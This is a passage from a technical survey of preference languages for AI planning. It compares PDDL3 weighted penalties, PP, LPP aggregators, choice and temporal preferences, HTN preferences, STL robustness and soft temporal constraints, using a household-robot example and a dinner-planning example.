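Violating an unnamed preference adds 1 to a metric that the planner minimises. The grammar allows preferences in the constraints of a problem file but not in those of a domain file. A rule that applies to all of a household robot's tasks must therefore be a hard constraint, or the family has to repeat it as a preference in every problem file.

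The next table gives the costs of plans A, B, C and D. Plan D is plan A with the nursery in place of the hall, and it breaks both W1 and W2.

| Plan | Breaks | Cost | Cost if W2's penalty is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | W1 | 5 | 5 |
| B | W2 | 3 | 6 |
| C | W3 | 10 | 10 |
| D | W1, W2 | 8 | 11 |

If these were the only plans, a planner that minimises the metric would choose B. If it could choose any plan, it would choose one that keeps all three wishes, with a metric value of 0. Suppose the parents decide that the baby's sleep matters more than the order of breakfast and medicine, and raise the penalty for W2 from 3 to 6. The planner now chooses A, as they wanted. But D now has a higher metric value than C, so if those two were the only options, the robot would leave the stove on. Any penalty above 5 for W2 has both effects, unless the parents also raise the penalty for W3.

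### What counts as one violation

Gerevini and Long illustrate the counting with a group of tourists who should all visit Paris:

```
(preference VisitParis (forall (?x - tourist) (sometime (at ?x Paris))))

(forall (?x - tourist) (preference VisitParis (sometime (at ?x Paris))))
```

The first line defines one preference for the whole group. If ten tourists miss Paris, the count is 1, the same as if only one of them had missed it. The second line creates a separate preference for each tourist, all with the same name, so the count is 10. With a penalty of 5 per violation, the same plan has a total penalty of 5 under the first version and 50 under the second. Under the first version, once one tourist has missed Paris, taking the others there doesn't reduce the penalty. In a third version, `(sometime (forall (?x - tourist) (at ?x Paris)))`, the tourists must all be in Paris at the same time.

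W2 is a single `always` constraint, so a robot that disturbs the baby ten times incurs the same penalty of 3 as one that does so once. To penalize each disturbance, the family can attach a preference to the precondition of an action, for example by making "the baby is awake" a soft precondition of entering the nursery. The robot may still enter while the baby sleeps, but each time it does, the preference's violation count increases by one. The competition's shopping domain has a preference of this kind on the action of driving away from a market, and a truck violates that preference each time it leaves purchased goods behind.

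The metric doesn't directly measure how badly a plan breaks a preference, but users can approximate this with several preferences. In one competition problem, trucks bring goods to a depot, where the stock of each type ranges from level 0 to level 4. Each type has three preferences: the final stock should be neither 0 nor 1 (penalty 12), neither 0 nor 2 (penalty 10), and neither 0 nor 3 (penalty 8). Level 0 breaks all three, for a total penalty of 30, and levels 1 to 4 have penalties of 12, 10, 8 and 0.

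### The weighted sum as a model of what people want

Because penalties add up, breaking many minor wishes can outweigh breaking a serious one. If the family adds eleven minor wishes without names, a plan that breaks all of them has a total penalty of 11 and ranks below a plan that only leaves the stove on. The family can prevent this by making W3 hard, but then the robot can't do any of the job if no plan satisfies W3. Or they can make each penalty larger than the sum of all smaller ones, such as 4, 2 and 1 for three wishes. This requires an upper limit on the total penalty for the lesser wishes. A preference on a precondition may have no such limit, because a longer plan can break it more times.

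Gerevini and Long noticed the same difficulty with time and fuel, where the penalty for an important wish would have to exceed any amount that a plan could use. They suggest a metric that isn't linear:

```
(:metric minimize (+ (is-violated C) (- 1 (/ 1 (total-time)))))
```

If every plan takes at least one unit of time, the second term lies between 0 and 1. A plan that satisfies C therefore always ranks above one that doesn't, and time matters only when comparing plans that both satisfy C or both violate it.

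Choosing the weights is a harder problem. In one of Gerevini and Long's examples, someone has three jobs to finish and would also like to take a coffee break, preferably with colleagues, and to review a paper. Getting home at a reasonable time matters more to this person than the review or the company. Their metric adds a penalty of 5 for each hour of work, 4 for missing the sociable break, 2 for having no break at all and 1 for leaving the paper unreviewed, and lower totals are better. Working four hours without a break or the review totals 27, six hours with the review and a coffee alone totals 34, and eight hours with everything totals 40, so the first plan is best. With these weights, all three extras together offset 7 points, or 84 minutes of work. If each hour added 1 point instead of 5, the totals would be 11, 10 and 8, which reverses the ranking. We can't determine which rate is right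 from the person's description, because it doesn't specify how much more getting home matters. Someone who had only an order of importance in mind would have to make up a rate.

The sum also counts each wish independently. Violating W1 adds 5 to the metric whether or not the plan also violates W2, though the family may feel that a late breakfast and a crying baby together are worse than the two separately. PDDL3 can express such a connection with an extra term in the metric, such as `(* 4 (is-violated w1) (is-violated w2))`, which adds 4 only when the plan violates both wishes. It can also use a single preference whose formula covers several conditions. The formula for the sociable break, for example, requires the person to be in the coffee room at coffee time, so skipping coffee violates both break preferences and adds 6, while having coffee alone adds 4. In either case, the user has to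 think of the connection in advance. A wish that applies only when another one fails is harder to express, and Gerevini and Long list conditional preferences among the extensions they would like to see.

Gerevini and Long called the weights a first attempt and planned to describe a qualitative alternative later. They defended weights as simple and suited to a competition, where organisers need an unambiguous way to rank different planners' plans. This is a good argument for a benchmark, since the weights don't have to match anyone's real wishes as long as every planner faces the same ones. It is much weaker for the family with the robot. There were alternatives from early on. For example, Son and Pontelli's *Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming* let users put their preferences in order without giving them numbers. Even so, PDDL3 turns every preference into a number, and the survey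 *Answer Set Planning* (2022) describes most preference planners in the literature as "cost optimal".

### Constraints on actions

All ten operators describe states. Gerevini and Long saw some value in constraints on actions too but left them out of the first version. *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* (Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala, 2022) added them. It shows that two plans can pass through the same states and still differ in a way that matters to someone. Suppose the robot can put breakfast on the table by cooking it or by heating a ready meal, and both actions change the nine propositions in the same way. The action constraint `(sometime cook)` can require home cooking, which no constraint on states can do.

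The 2022 language keeps the untimed operators apart from `at end` and applies them to actions. `at-most-once` now means literally once, because two consecutive uses of an action are two occurrences. The language also has two new operators:

- `(always-next φ ψ)` requires that an action of type ψ come immediately after every action of type φ. A plan therefore can't end with an action of type φ.
- `(pattern φ₁ … φₖ)` requires actions of the given types in the given order, with any other actions in between.

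The first reintroduces a form of "next", which causes less trouble here because the plans are strictly sequential. The literal version of W2 still can't be expressed, because "never *enter* the nursery while the baby sleeps" combines an action with a state. Bonassi and colleagues left such mixed constraints and preferences over actions to future work. In ordinary PDDL, the family can make "the baby is awake" a precondition of entering the nursery.

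The experiments in the 2022 paper used the constraints as advice to the planner. Bonassi and colleagues took 160 problems from five domains of the 2006 competition and wrote constraints that rule out wasteful behaviour, such as lifting the same crate twice. LAMA, a widely used classical planner, solved 135 problems without the advice and 152 with it. Its plans became about 40 actions shorter on average in the shopping domain, but slightly longer in two other domains. The researchers could express the same advice as PDDL3 state constraints in only three domains. On the 100 problems in those domains, LAMA solved 75 without advice, 86 with state constraints and 92 with action constraints. These results show that the language is a convenient way for experts to guide a search. The paper did not test whether ordinary users could state their wishes in it.

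### How far planners support the language

Five of the twelve planners that competed in 2006 could handle PDDL3 features, according to Gerevini's slides, *5th International Planning Competition*. Green and colleagues rate planner support for constraints as "Medium" and the use of constraints as "Low".

Hard constraints without clock times are the best supported. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) tests four programs that rewrite such constraints into an ordinary planning problem. The 280 test problems are based on the domains of the most recent planning competition and use the operators `always`, `sometime`, `at-most-once`, `sometime-before` and `sometime-after`. With the three best programs, the planner LAMA solved 238 to 246 problems. The fourth reached 158, partly because it could not handle two of the seven domains. The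 paper leaves numerical conditions and timed operators to future work.

The most extensive comparison for those features is Bonassi and colleagues' 2024 paper, which covers hard constraints on 512 problems with many numerical quantities. They found only three existing planners that accept such problems directly. OPTIC solved 71, MIPS-XXL 68 and SGPlan 35, while their own rewriting method, combined with a numerical planner, solved 351. The gap is partly due to the choice of problems, because OPTIC could not read 192 of them as their goals were written. On the remaining 320, the new method solved 190 and OPTIC 71. In the three domains with the fewest numerical quantities, MIPS-XXL or OPTIC beat the new method. OPTIC was also unstable on some problems with `within`, `always-within` and `hold-during`. The new method accepts every operator but counts steps rather than clock time, so it doesn't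 help a family whose cooking time depends on the clock.

The earlier *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks* (2017) keeps real durations and interprets all ten operators as conditions on time intervals, though again only as hard constraints. People who need preferences sometimes encode them by hand. *Configuration Migration Planning through Decoupled Modeling and Searching* (2026), which plans the order of updates to a system, needs soft rules of the form "this update before that one", much like W1. Its planning model represents these rules with an extra fact rather than `sometime-before`. The fact becomes true when two updates come in the wrong order, and the plan can then continue only by incurring a penalty.

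## Languages that rank trajectories

PDDL3 ranks plans by adding up penalties. Around the same time, other researchers designed languages in which users list alternatives from best to worst and then choose a rule for combining the lists. These languages differ mainly in their combination rules, and changing the rule can reverse a ranking of plans.

### Desires, priorities and combinations in PP

PP is the preference language of *Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming*. It has three layers:

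- A *basic desire* is a temporal formula that a trajectory either satisfies or doesn't. It can refer to states, to actions and to the final state, and its temporal operators can be nested.
- An *atomic preference*, written `φ₁ ◁ φ₂ ◁ … ◁ φₙ`, puts basic desires in order of importance. To compare two trajectories, one looks for the first desire that only one of them satisfies, and that trajectory is better.
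- A *general preference* combines atomic preferences with the operators `&`, `|` and `!`, or puts them in order with another `◁`.

Son and Pontelli illustrate PP with someone who travels to school and stops for coffee on the way. The desire *time* is to use the fastest available transport (a taxi) on every leg, and *cost* is to use the cheapest (walking). No trip satisfies both, so a traveller in a hurry can rank *time* first by writing `time ◁ cost`, and one with time to spare can reverse the order.

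For a traveller who cares equally about time and cost, PP offers two ways to combine the preferences. `time & cost` ranks one trip above another only if it is better on both counts. `time | cost` also ranks it higher if it is better on one count and indistinguishable on the other.

| Trip | *time* | *cost* |
|---|---|---|
| taxi, then taxi | satisfied | not satisfied |
| on foot, then on foot | not satisfied | satisfied |
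| on foot, then taxi | not satisfied | not satisfied |

`time & cost` ranks none of these trips above another, because a trip would have to satisfy both desires to be better on both counts, and none does. `time | cost` ranks the mixed trip, which satisfies neither desire, below the other two but doesn't rank those two against each other.

The operator `!` reverses a ranking. Under Son and Pontelli's definitions, `!time` and *cost* have different best trips, although Son and Pontelli claim they have the same ones. The mixed trip is among the best under `!time`, because one slow leg is enough to violate *time*, but under *cost* it is worse than walking both legs.

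PP can also rank trips by the number of desires they satisfy. For two desires, the formula is `(φ ∧ ψ) ◁ (φ ∨ ψ) ◁ (¬φ ∧ ¬ψ)`. The formula can grow exponentially with the number of desires. Son and Pontelli think users are more likely to rank at least some of their preferences by importance, which keeps the formula manageable.

### Alternatives with values in LPP

Bienvenu and colleagues based their language, LPP, on PP. They added variables, so Claire, the tired and hungry diner from their paper, can refer to cooking *something* without naming every dish. They also attached a value to each alternative:

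`φ₀[v₀] ≫ φ₁[v₁] ≫ … ≫ φₙ[vₙ]`

The value measures how far an alternative is from the ideal, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). The first alternative must have the value 0, and values must increase from left to right. A plan receives the value of the first alternative it satisfies, or 1 if it satisfies none. Users can replace the numbers with ordered words, such as "best", "good", "indifferent", "bad" and "worst".

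LPP's ordering also differs from PP's `◁` in how it treats plans that satisfy several desires. Suppose Claire likes spaghetti best, then pizza, then crêpes. If she writes this order in PP, a plan in which she eats both pizza and crêpes is better than one in which she eats only pizza, because it satisfies an extra desire. In LPP, both plans receive the value of pizza.

LPP has three ways to build a larger preference, which again has a value between 0 and 1:

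- The *conditional* `γ : Ψ` has the value of Ψ if the condition γ is true of the plan, and 0 if it isn't.
- *General And*, `Ψ₁ & Ψ₂`, has the larger of the two values, which is the worse one.
- *General Or*, `Ψ₁ | Ψ₂`, has the smaller of the two values.

At the top level, users can instead combine preferences with an *aggregator*. `lex` compares plans on the most important preference and uses the next one only to break ties. `leximin` sorts each plan's values from best to worst before comparing them, regardless of which preference each value belongs to. `sum` adds the values.

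### Four dinners

Claire has one preference about food and one about time and effort:

- **Food:** spaghetti [0] ≫ pizza [0.4] ≫ crêpes [0.5]
- **Time:** take-out [0] ≫ cooking without leaving home [0.2] ≫ a restaurant [0.7] ≫ cooking after going out [0.9]

At the start she is at home with a clean kitchen and the ingredients for crêpes. She knows how to make crêpes and spaghetti. Bienvenu and colleagues compare four plans:

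| Plan | What Claire does | Food | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | cooks crêpes, eats them and washes up | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| s2 | drives to the shop for ingredients, then cooks spaghetti at home | 0 | 0.9 |
| s3 | drives to an Italian restaurant, eats spaghetti and drives home | 0 | 0.7 |
| s4 | orders a pizza and eats it at home | 0.4 | 0 |

The next table gives the values that each rule compares and the resulting ranking, with the best plan first.

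| Rule | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `lex(food, time)` | 0.5, 0.2 | 0, 0.9 | 0, 0.7 | 0.4, 0 | s3, s2, s4, s1 |
| `leximin(food, time)` | 0.2, 0.5 | 0, 0.9 | 0, 0.7 | 0, 0.4 | s4, s3, s2, s1 |
| `sum(food, time)` | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | s4, then s1 and s3 tied, then s2 |
| General And | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | s4, s1, s3, s2 |
| General Or | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | s2, s3 and s4 tied, then s1 |

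Under `lex`, the two spaghetti plans come first because food matters most to Claire. The restaurant ranks above the trip to the shop because it better satisfies her preference about time. The pizza takes the least effort, but this doesn't improve its rank. If Claire puts time first, the ranking becomes s4, s1, s3, s2, and the trip to the shop falls from second place to last.

Under `sum`, a good value on one preference can make up for a bad one on the other. The crêpes are 0.5 worse than the restaurant's spaghetti on food and 0.5 better on time, so s1 and s3 tie.

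A conditional preference can favour a plan that does badly under most of these rules. Suppose Claire prefers to stay in and cook if she starts with the ingredients for something she can make. She does have them, so s1 has the value 0 and the other three plans have 1. If she had started without any ingredients, every plan would have had the value 0.

### What each rule leaves out

LPP's `leximin` rule compares the best values first, whereas in work on fair division the name usually refers to a rule that compares the worst values first and so protects whoever is worst off. Plans s2, s3 and s4 each fully satisfy one preference, so under LPP's rule they all beat s1, which does moderately well on both. Comparing the worst values first would move s1 from last to second, giving the order s4, s1, s3, s2. LPP's rule likewise ranks a plan with the values 0 and 1 above one with the values 0.1 and 0.1.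 Bienvenu and colleagues suggest `leximin` for preferences of equal importance, but it does not suit a user who wants no preference badly neglected. If every preference is all-or-nothing, the two versions agree, because both then rank plans by how many preferences they satisfy.

General And scores a plan only by its worst (highest) value. Suppose Claire drives to the shop and back but then makes crêpes after all. This plan has the values 0.5 for food and 0.9 for time, so General And gives it 0.9, the same as s2, even though s2 gives her the dish she likes best. `lex`, `leximin` and `sum` all rank s2 higher.

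The effect is stronger with all-or-nothing wishes. If the family in the earlier example joins W1, W2 and W3 with General And, plans A, B, C and D all have the value 1, although D breaks two wishes and the others break one each. Once the robot has to break one wish, the ranking no longer favours plans that keep the others.

General Or has the opposite fault, since it depends only on the best value. It ties s2 with s3, although both give Claire spaghetti and s3 takes less effort. The first version of LPP, in Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith's *Planning with Qualitative Temporal Preferences*, included a remedy for both operators. The aggregator `lexand` ranks plans by General And and breaks ties with `lex`, and `lexor` does the same for General Or. The 2011 definition of LPP omits both aggregators.

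The rules also use the values differently. `lex` compares food with food and time with time, so only the order within each list matters. General And, General Or and `leximin` compare values across the lists, so Claire must decide whether crêpes are closer to her ideal than a trip to a restaurant. If she changes the value of crêpes from 0.5 to 0.8, the ranking under `lex` stays the same, but General And now puts s3 ahead of s1. `sum` also depends on the size of the differences, so Claire needs numbers much like the penalties in a PDDL3 metric.

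Bienvenu and colleagues describe LPP as a qualitative language and argue that qualitative preferences are much easier to obtain from people than quantitative ones. This is plausible for `lex` but less so for `sum`. They report that people who used or reviewed their work found the aggregators useful, but acknowledge that no usability study has confirmed this.

For the family with the robot, raising the penalty for disturbing the baby also moved plan C, which leaves the stove on, ahead of plan D. `lex` avoids this side effect. With `lex(W3, W1, W2)`, the ranking is B, A, D, C. If the parents care more about the baby's sleep than the order of breakfast and medicine, they can write `lex(W3, W2, W1)`, which gives A, B, D, C. With W3 first, plan C is last however they order the other two wishes.

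Grandi, Lorini and colleagues also use priorities of this kind in their work on ethical planning. They express an agent's values as LTLf formulas and rank the values by priority. A strict order suits a value such as safety, which most people wouldn't want a robot to trade for convenience. It suits graded wishes less well, because if Claire puts food first, the smallest difference in food outweighs any difference in time.

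### Choice preferences and temporal preferences

In *Domain-Specific Preferences for Causal Reasoning and Planning*, Delgrande, Schaub and Tompits distinguish between preferences about what happens and preferences about the order in which things happen. In their example of an evening out, preferring Japanese to French food is a *choice preference*, which they would write `french ≤c japanese`. Preferring to eat before the film is a *temporal preference*, `dinner ≤t film`. The preferred food is on the right of `≤c`, but the event that should come earlier is on the left of `≤t`.

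Choice preferences compare two plans by what one achieves at some point and the other never does. A plan H′ is at least as good as H if, for everything that only H achieves, H′ achieves something that H does not and that ranks at least as high. Under `french ≤c japanese`, an evening with both meals ranks highest, followed by Japanese food alone, French food alone, and no dinner.

The user's statement doesn't imply that "no dinner" should come last, since someone who prefers Japanese to French food may not want to eat at all. A later paper by Schaub, Delgrande and Tompits, *A General Framework for Expressing Preferences in Causal Reasoning and Planning*, describes a more cautious rule. With this single preference, the rule ranks one evening above another only if the better one includes Japanese food and the worse one includes French food but no Japanese. An evening without dinner then can't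 be compared with any other, and it counts as one of the preferred evenings because no other evening ranks above it. Users who want dinner can add `¬french ≤c french`, which means that having French food is better than not having it.

The original rule has another weakness. Suppose someone likes Japanese and Italian food equally and likes both better than an appetizer. Compare three evenings:

1. Italian food with an appetizer
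2. Japanese food alone
3. Italian food alone

Evening 2 is at least as good as evening 1, because Japanese food matches the Italian food and outranks the appetizer. Evening 3 is at least as good as evening 2, because the person likes the two cuisines equally. But evening 3 is not at least as good as evening 1, because it has nothing to match the appetizer. Delgrande and colleagues give an abstract example of this form to show that the comparison isn't transitive. They then make it transitive by adding the missing comparisons, including that evening 3 is at least as good as evening 1. Evening 1 was already at least as good as evening 3, so the two now tie and the appetizer no longer makes a difference between them.

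A plan violates the temporal preference `dinner ≤t film` if both events happen and the film comes first. One plan is at least as good as another if it violates no temporal preference that the other satisfies. Only the first occurrence of each event counts, though Schaub and colleagues mention variants that use the last occurrence or any occurrence.

This makes a temporal preference weaker than W1. The family could write `breakfast ≤t medicine`, and plan A would violate it. The shortest plans, in which the robot gives the medicine and never serves breakfast, break W1 but wouldn't violate this preference, because only one of the two events happens.

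The distinction between choice and temporal preferences is a matter of convenience. Adding propositions such as "dinner at step 3" and "film at step 5" turns a temporal preference into choice preferences, though, as usual, it increases the number of states. The same method turns preferences over actions into preferences over states.

Schaub and colleagues also proposed a more general language, in which a formula describes a *pair* of trajectories and is true if one is preferable to the other. It can express that a plan is better the earlier it reaches a condition such as the man having had his medicine. To say this in LPP, the family would have to list a separate alternative for each possible step. The general language can also express PP and part of PDDL3.

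Comparing whole trajectories avoids a problem with an earlier approach (Son and Pontelli, 2002), which compared the actions of two plans at the same step. Delgrande and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers a banana to an apple. An apple can be eaten at step 1, but a banana has to be peeled first, so it is eaten at step 2. Because the two acts of eating never fall on the same step, the approach can't compare the plans. A formula such as "eats a banana at some point" does not depend on when the banana is eaten.

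### Preferences over how to do a task

The preferences described so far are about states and single actions, but people also have preferences about how to carry out larger tasks. An extension of LPP lets users express these in Golog, a programming language for building procedures from actions. For example, Claire can say that she prefers to wash the dishes at some point after she completes a particular cooking procedure.

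*On Planning with Preferences in HTN* (Sohrabi and McIlraith, 2009) adapted LPP to hierarchical task network (HTN) planning. An HTN planner starts with tasks and breaks them into smaller tasks until only single actions remain. A *method* is one way of breaking down a task. In the paper's travel example, the task of arranging a trip consists of arranging transport, accommodation and local transport. One method for arranging transport is to book a flight and then pay for it.

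Their language adds the expression `apply(n)`, which is true when the planner uses the method named *n*. A traveller who would rather drive than fly can write `by-car-trans [0] ≫ by-flight [0.4]`, where each name stands for using that method at some point. Travellers can also state a preference for one rental company's SUV over another's, or ask the planner to reserve the hotel before arranging any transport.

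Preferences can also order whole tasks. In the robot's house, `before(make-breakfast, give-medicine)` could require the robot to finish every part of making breakfast before giving the medicine. If making breakfast includes turning off the stove, plan C satisfies W1 but violates this preference, because the robot gives the medicine while the stove is still on. To express the same preference through single actions, the family would have to work out which actions belong to each task.

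HTN methods contain ordering rules, such as booking before paying, but these are hard constraints. Sohrabi and McIlraith's language lets users state similar rules as preferences.

### Complete and partial rankings

A ranking is *complete* if, for any two plans, it either ranks one above the other or ties them. A *partial* ranking may leave two plans incomparable. Every LPP preference gives a complete ranking, because every plan has values on the same scale. PP and the language of choice and temporal preferences can leave plans incomparable.

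A tie and incomparability are different judgements. Under `sum`, s1 and s3 tie, so even the smallest improvement to the restaurant trip would put s3 ahead. If Claire can't say whether crêpes at home are better than spaghetti in a restaurant, a slightly shorter drive won't help her decide. Schaub and colleagues value partial rankings because they distinguish ties from incomparability. Delgrande and colleagues also call partial rankings more general than the total order that Son and Pontelli assumed in 2002.

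Bienvenu and colleagues defend complete rankings for several reasons. Decision theory treats completeness as an axiom of an agent's preferences. PP's combinations leave a great many plans incomparable, as `time & cost` does with the trips to school. Complete rankings also make plans easier to compare. In CP-nets, a notation for preferences that hold "all other things being equal", deciding whether one outcome is preferable to another can be NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

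The computational argument applies only to some partial rankings. In PP, for example, one can compare two given plans by checking which desires each satisfies and then following the definitions of the operators. The appeal to decision theory is also limited, because an axiom describes how an ideal agent would rank things, and Claire may have no settled view about crêpes and restaurants. If she doesn't, LPP still ranks her plans, but the ranking depends on numbers she had to make up.

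A partial ranking can narrow Claire's dinner options without such numbers. Suppose one plan is better than another only if it is better on food or time and no worse on the other, as under PP's `|`. Then s3 beats s2, since both offer spaghetti and the restaurant takes less effort, and s4 beats s1 on both counts. The other four pairs are incomparable. This leaves s3 and s4, so Claire can choose between spaghetti at a restaurant and pizza at home. The result holds for any values that keep the order within each list. Every rule in the table above also ranks s3 or s4 first, although s2 ties for first under General Or.

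Partial rankings are less useful when there are many wishes or nobody is available to choose. If only plans A, B, C and D are possible and the family gives no order of importance, the ranking removes only D, because A and B are both better than it. None of the remaining three plans ranks above another, so the robot may choose C and leave the stove on, even though the family would have put that plan last if asked.

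## Deadlines, durations and degrees of satisfaction

Most of the family's wishes so far have been about the order of events. Suppose the man's doctor also wants him to have his medicine within 30 minutes of breakfast. In plans E and F, the robot goes through the hall to the kitchen, turns the stove on, cooks breakfast, turns the stove off, cleans the kitchen and gives the medicine. As before, cooking takes 15 minutes, and moving or switching the stove takes one. Giving the medicine also takes one. The plans differ only in the cleaning, which is a 10-minute wipe in plan E and a 35-minute scrub in plan F.

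| State | New in this state | Minute in plan E | Minute in plan F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | breakfast served | 18 | 18 |
| 5 | stove off | 19 | 19 |
| 6 | kitchen clean | 29 | 54 |
| 7 | medicine given | 30 | 55 |

The gap between breakfast and medicine is 12 minutes in plan E and 37 in plan F, so only plan E follows the doctor's advice. But both plans pass through the same eight states in the same order, so every LTLf formula has the same truth value for both. Counting steps doesn't distinguish them either, because the medicine comes three steps after breakfast in each plan.

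### Intervals and robustness

Metric temporal logic (MTL), which Ron Koymans introduced in 1990, attaches time intervals to the temporal operators. `F[a,b] φ` is true at time *t* if φ is true at some time from *t* + *a* to *t* + *b*, and `G[a,b] φ` is true if φ is true throughout that interval. The doctor's rule becomes `G (breakfast → F[0,30] medicine)`, which plan E satisfies and plan F violates. PDDL3's `always-within` expresses the same rule when its number stands for minutes.

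Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic proposed in 2004, also uses intervals, but its basic statements compare measured quantities with limits, as in `noise ≤ 50`. This makes it possible to compute how far a signal is from the limit. The result is the formula's *robustness*:

- `x ≤ c` scores *c* − *x*(*t*), and `x ≥ c` scores *x*(*t*) − *c*.
- `¬φ` scores minus the score of φ.
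- `φ ∧ ψ` has the smaller of the two scores, and `φ ∨ ψ` the larger.
- `G[a,b] φ` has the minimum of φ's scores over the interval, and `F[a,b] φ` the maximum.

The formula is true if its score is positive and false if it is negative. A score of zero does not determine whether the formula is true.

Suppose a microphone at the nursery door measures the noise once a minute while the robot works. The parents want the noise to stay at or below 50 decibels from minute 0 to minute 4, and to drop to 40 or less at some point from minute 2 to minute 4. The formula is `G[0,4] (noise ≤ 50) ∧ F[2,4] (noise ≤ 40)`.

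| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 38 | 44 | 47 | 41 | 36 |
| 50 − noise | 12 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| 40 − noise | | | −7 | −1 | 4 |

The "always" part scores 3, the minimum of its row, and the "eventually" part scores 4, the maximum of its row. The whole formula therefore scores 3. The formula would still be true if every measurement were off by less than 3 decibels. Knowing this margin is useful to an engineer who has to allow for noisy sensors or an imprecise motor.

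But a robustness score measures distance from violation, which may not match how much anyone cares. A steady 20 decibels scores 20 and a steady 30 scores 10, although the baby may sleep equally well through both. The score also depends on the units. If the family adds that the porridge must be at least 60 °C, and it is 62 °C, the 2-degree margin becomes the overall score. In Fahrenheit the same margin is 3.6, so the noise determines the score again. Making the porridge hotter therefore raises the score in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit. Rescaling each quantity can fix this, but somebody has to decide how many degrees should count as much as one decibel.

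The score can fail to reflect how late a plan is. A common convention gives a proposition the value 1 when it is true and −1 when it is false. Plan F then scores −1 on the doctor's rule, and so would a plan that gives the medicine five hours after breakfast. A variant called *time robustness* measures how far events could shift in time before the verdict changes. By this measure, plan E would have 18 minutes to spare and plan F would be 7 minutes late, but the measure wouldn't show how bad it is to be 7 minutes late.

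### Truth by degrees

Shaull Almagor, Udi Boker and Orna Kupferman developed logics in the 2010s that let users write such judgements into the formula. Truth values range from 0 to 1. As with robustness, "and" takes the smaller value and "or" the larger, but the value of `¬φ` is 1 minus the value of `φ`. *Quality operators* change or combine values, for example by scaling one down or taking a weighted average. With MTL's intervals added, the family could grade the delay after breakfast as `F[0,30] medicine ∨ 0.6 · F[0,45] medicine`. Plan E gets 1, plan F gets 0.6, and a plan with an hour's delay gets 0.

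*Discounting* makes the value fall continuously. A discounted "eventually" multiplies the value of φ at each moment by a weight that shrinks with time, and takes the largest product. (Discounted rewards, covered in a later section, add these products instead.) If the weight halves every 30 minutes after breakfast, plan E gets 0.76 and plan F gets 0.43. Sooner is now always better, even within the first 30 minutes, where the doctor had no preference.

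Discounting has a stranger effect on "always". Since `G φ` stands for `¬F ¬φ`, late violations count for less than early ones. With the same weights, a plan that wakes the baby after 30 minutes scores 0.5 for `G asleep`, and one that wakes her after 90 minutes scores 0.875. This doesn't fit W2, though it might suit a wish to put off trouble for as long as possible.

### Values on the gaps between events

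Scheduling research attaches values to the time between events. It starts from the *simple temporal problem*, which has a variable for the time of each event and constraints of the form *a* ≤ *Y* − *X* ≤ *b*. *Uncertainty in Soft Temporal Constraint Problems* (Rossi, Venable and Yorke-Smith, 2011) explains that these constraints can be treated as distances in a graph. Each constraint gives an arrow of length *b* from *X* to *Y* and one of length −*a* back. A schedule exists exactly when no round trip has a negative total length, and standard shortest-path algorithms can check this in time proportional to the cube of the number of events. In plan F, the medicine must come at most 30 minutes after breakfast, but the work in between takes at least 37. The round trip has length 30 − 37 = −7, so the plan has no valid schedule.

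*Temporal Constraint Reasoning With Preferences* (Khatib, Morris and colleagues, 2001) added a function to each constraint that gives every permitted gap a value. One of its examples was the Landsat 7 satellite, which vibrates when its antenna turns towards a ground station. The vibration can spoil images, so the antenna should preferably not turn during a scan. A hard constraint would be too strict, however, because the damage occurs only intermittently.

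A common way to rate a schedule is by its lowest value. Suppose a car picks the man up 40 minutes after breakfast. The medicine works better the longer he waits after eating, up to the 30-minute limit, so a wait of *g* minutes has the value *g*/30. He would also like up to 30 minutes of rest between the medicine and the car, and a rest of *h* minutes has the value *h*/30. To find the best schedule, the solver picks a level and keeps only the gaps whose value is at least that high. At level 0.5, each gap must be at least 15 minutes, so both fit into the 40 minutes. At level 0.8, each must be at least 24 minutes, and the total of 48 is too long. The solver then repeatedly halves the range between a level that works and one that doesn't, which leads to 2/3, where both gaps are 20 minutes.

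This method is fast because each cut leaves an ordinary simple temporal problem. This requires every value function to be *semi-convex*, meaning that for each level, the gaps with at least that value form a single interval. "As early as possible" and "as close to 20 minutes as possible" both meet this condition. "Either with the meal or at least two hours later" doesn't, because a high cut leaves two separate intervals and the solver has to choose between them. With *n* such preferences, there can be 2^*n* combinations to try. Khatib and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for value functions of arbitrary shape.

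Looking only at the lowest value has the same drawback that General And had with Claire's dinners. *Optimizing Temporal Preferences* (Khatib, Morris and Morris) describes a Mars rover that takes two readings, one lasting three time units and the other one. Its computer must run during each reading but should otherwise stay off to save power. The long reading limits how highly the rule can rate any schedule, so schedules are rated equally whether the computer runs for one, two or three units for the short reading. This is called the *drowning effect* in the constraint literature. *Tractable Pareto Optimization of Temporal Preferences* (Khatib, 2003) notes that it limits the rule's practical usefulness.

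The repair restricts the gaps with the lowest value to their best achievable lengths, ignores them in the comparison and solves the problem again, repeating this until nothing is left to improve. In the resulting schedules, no gap can get a better value without another getting a worse one. The procedure remains fast, but it misses some good schedules. If two gaps must add up to ten units and longer is better for both, it can return only five and five, even though the family or the rover team might also accept two and eight.

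Adding the values would also avoid the ties. If all the value functions are linear, linear programming can find the best sum efficiently. In general, though, the sum doesn't work with the constraint-tightening methods behind these results, because they may derive the same constraint more than once. This doesn't affect a minimum, but it makes a sum count the same value twice.

Meeting as many deadlines as possible is also hard. *Maximum Satisfiability of Simple Temporal Problems* (Fichte, Groven and colleagues, 2026) studies how to satisfy as many constraints as possible when they cannot all be satisfied together. This is NP-hard, even though checking whether *all* of them can hold is easy. For *n* events and constraints with numbers no larger than *k*, the paper's algorithm has a running time that grows roughly as *k*^*n*. A PDDL3 metric that penalizes every missed deadline equally poses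 the same kind of problem, even after the planner has chosen its actions.

### Costs that grow with lateness

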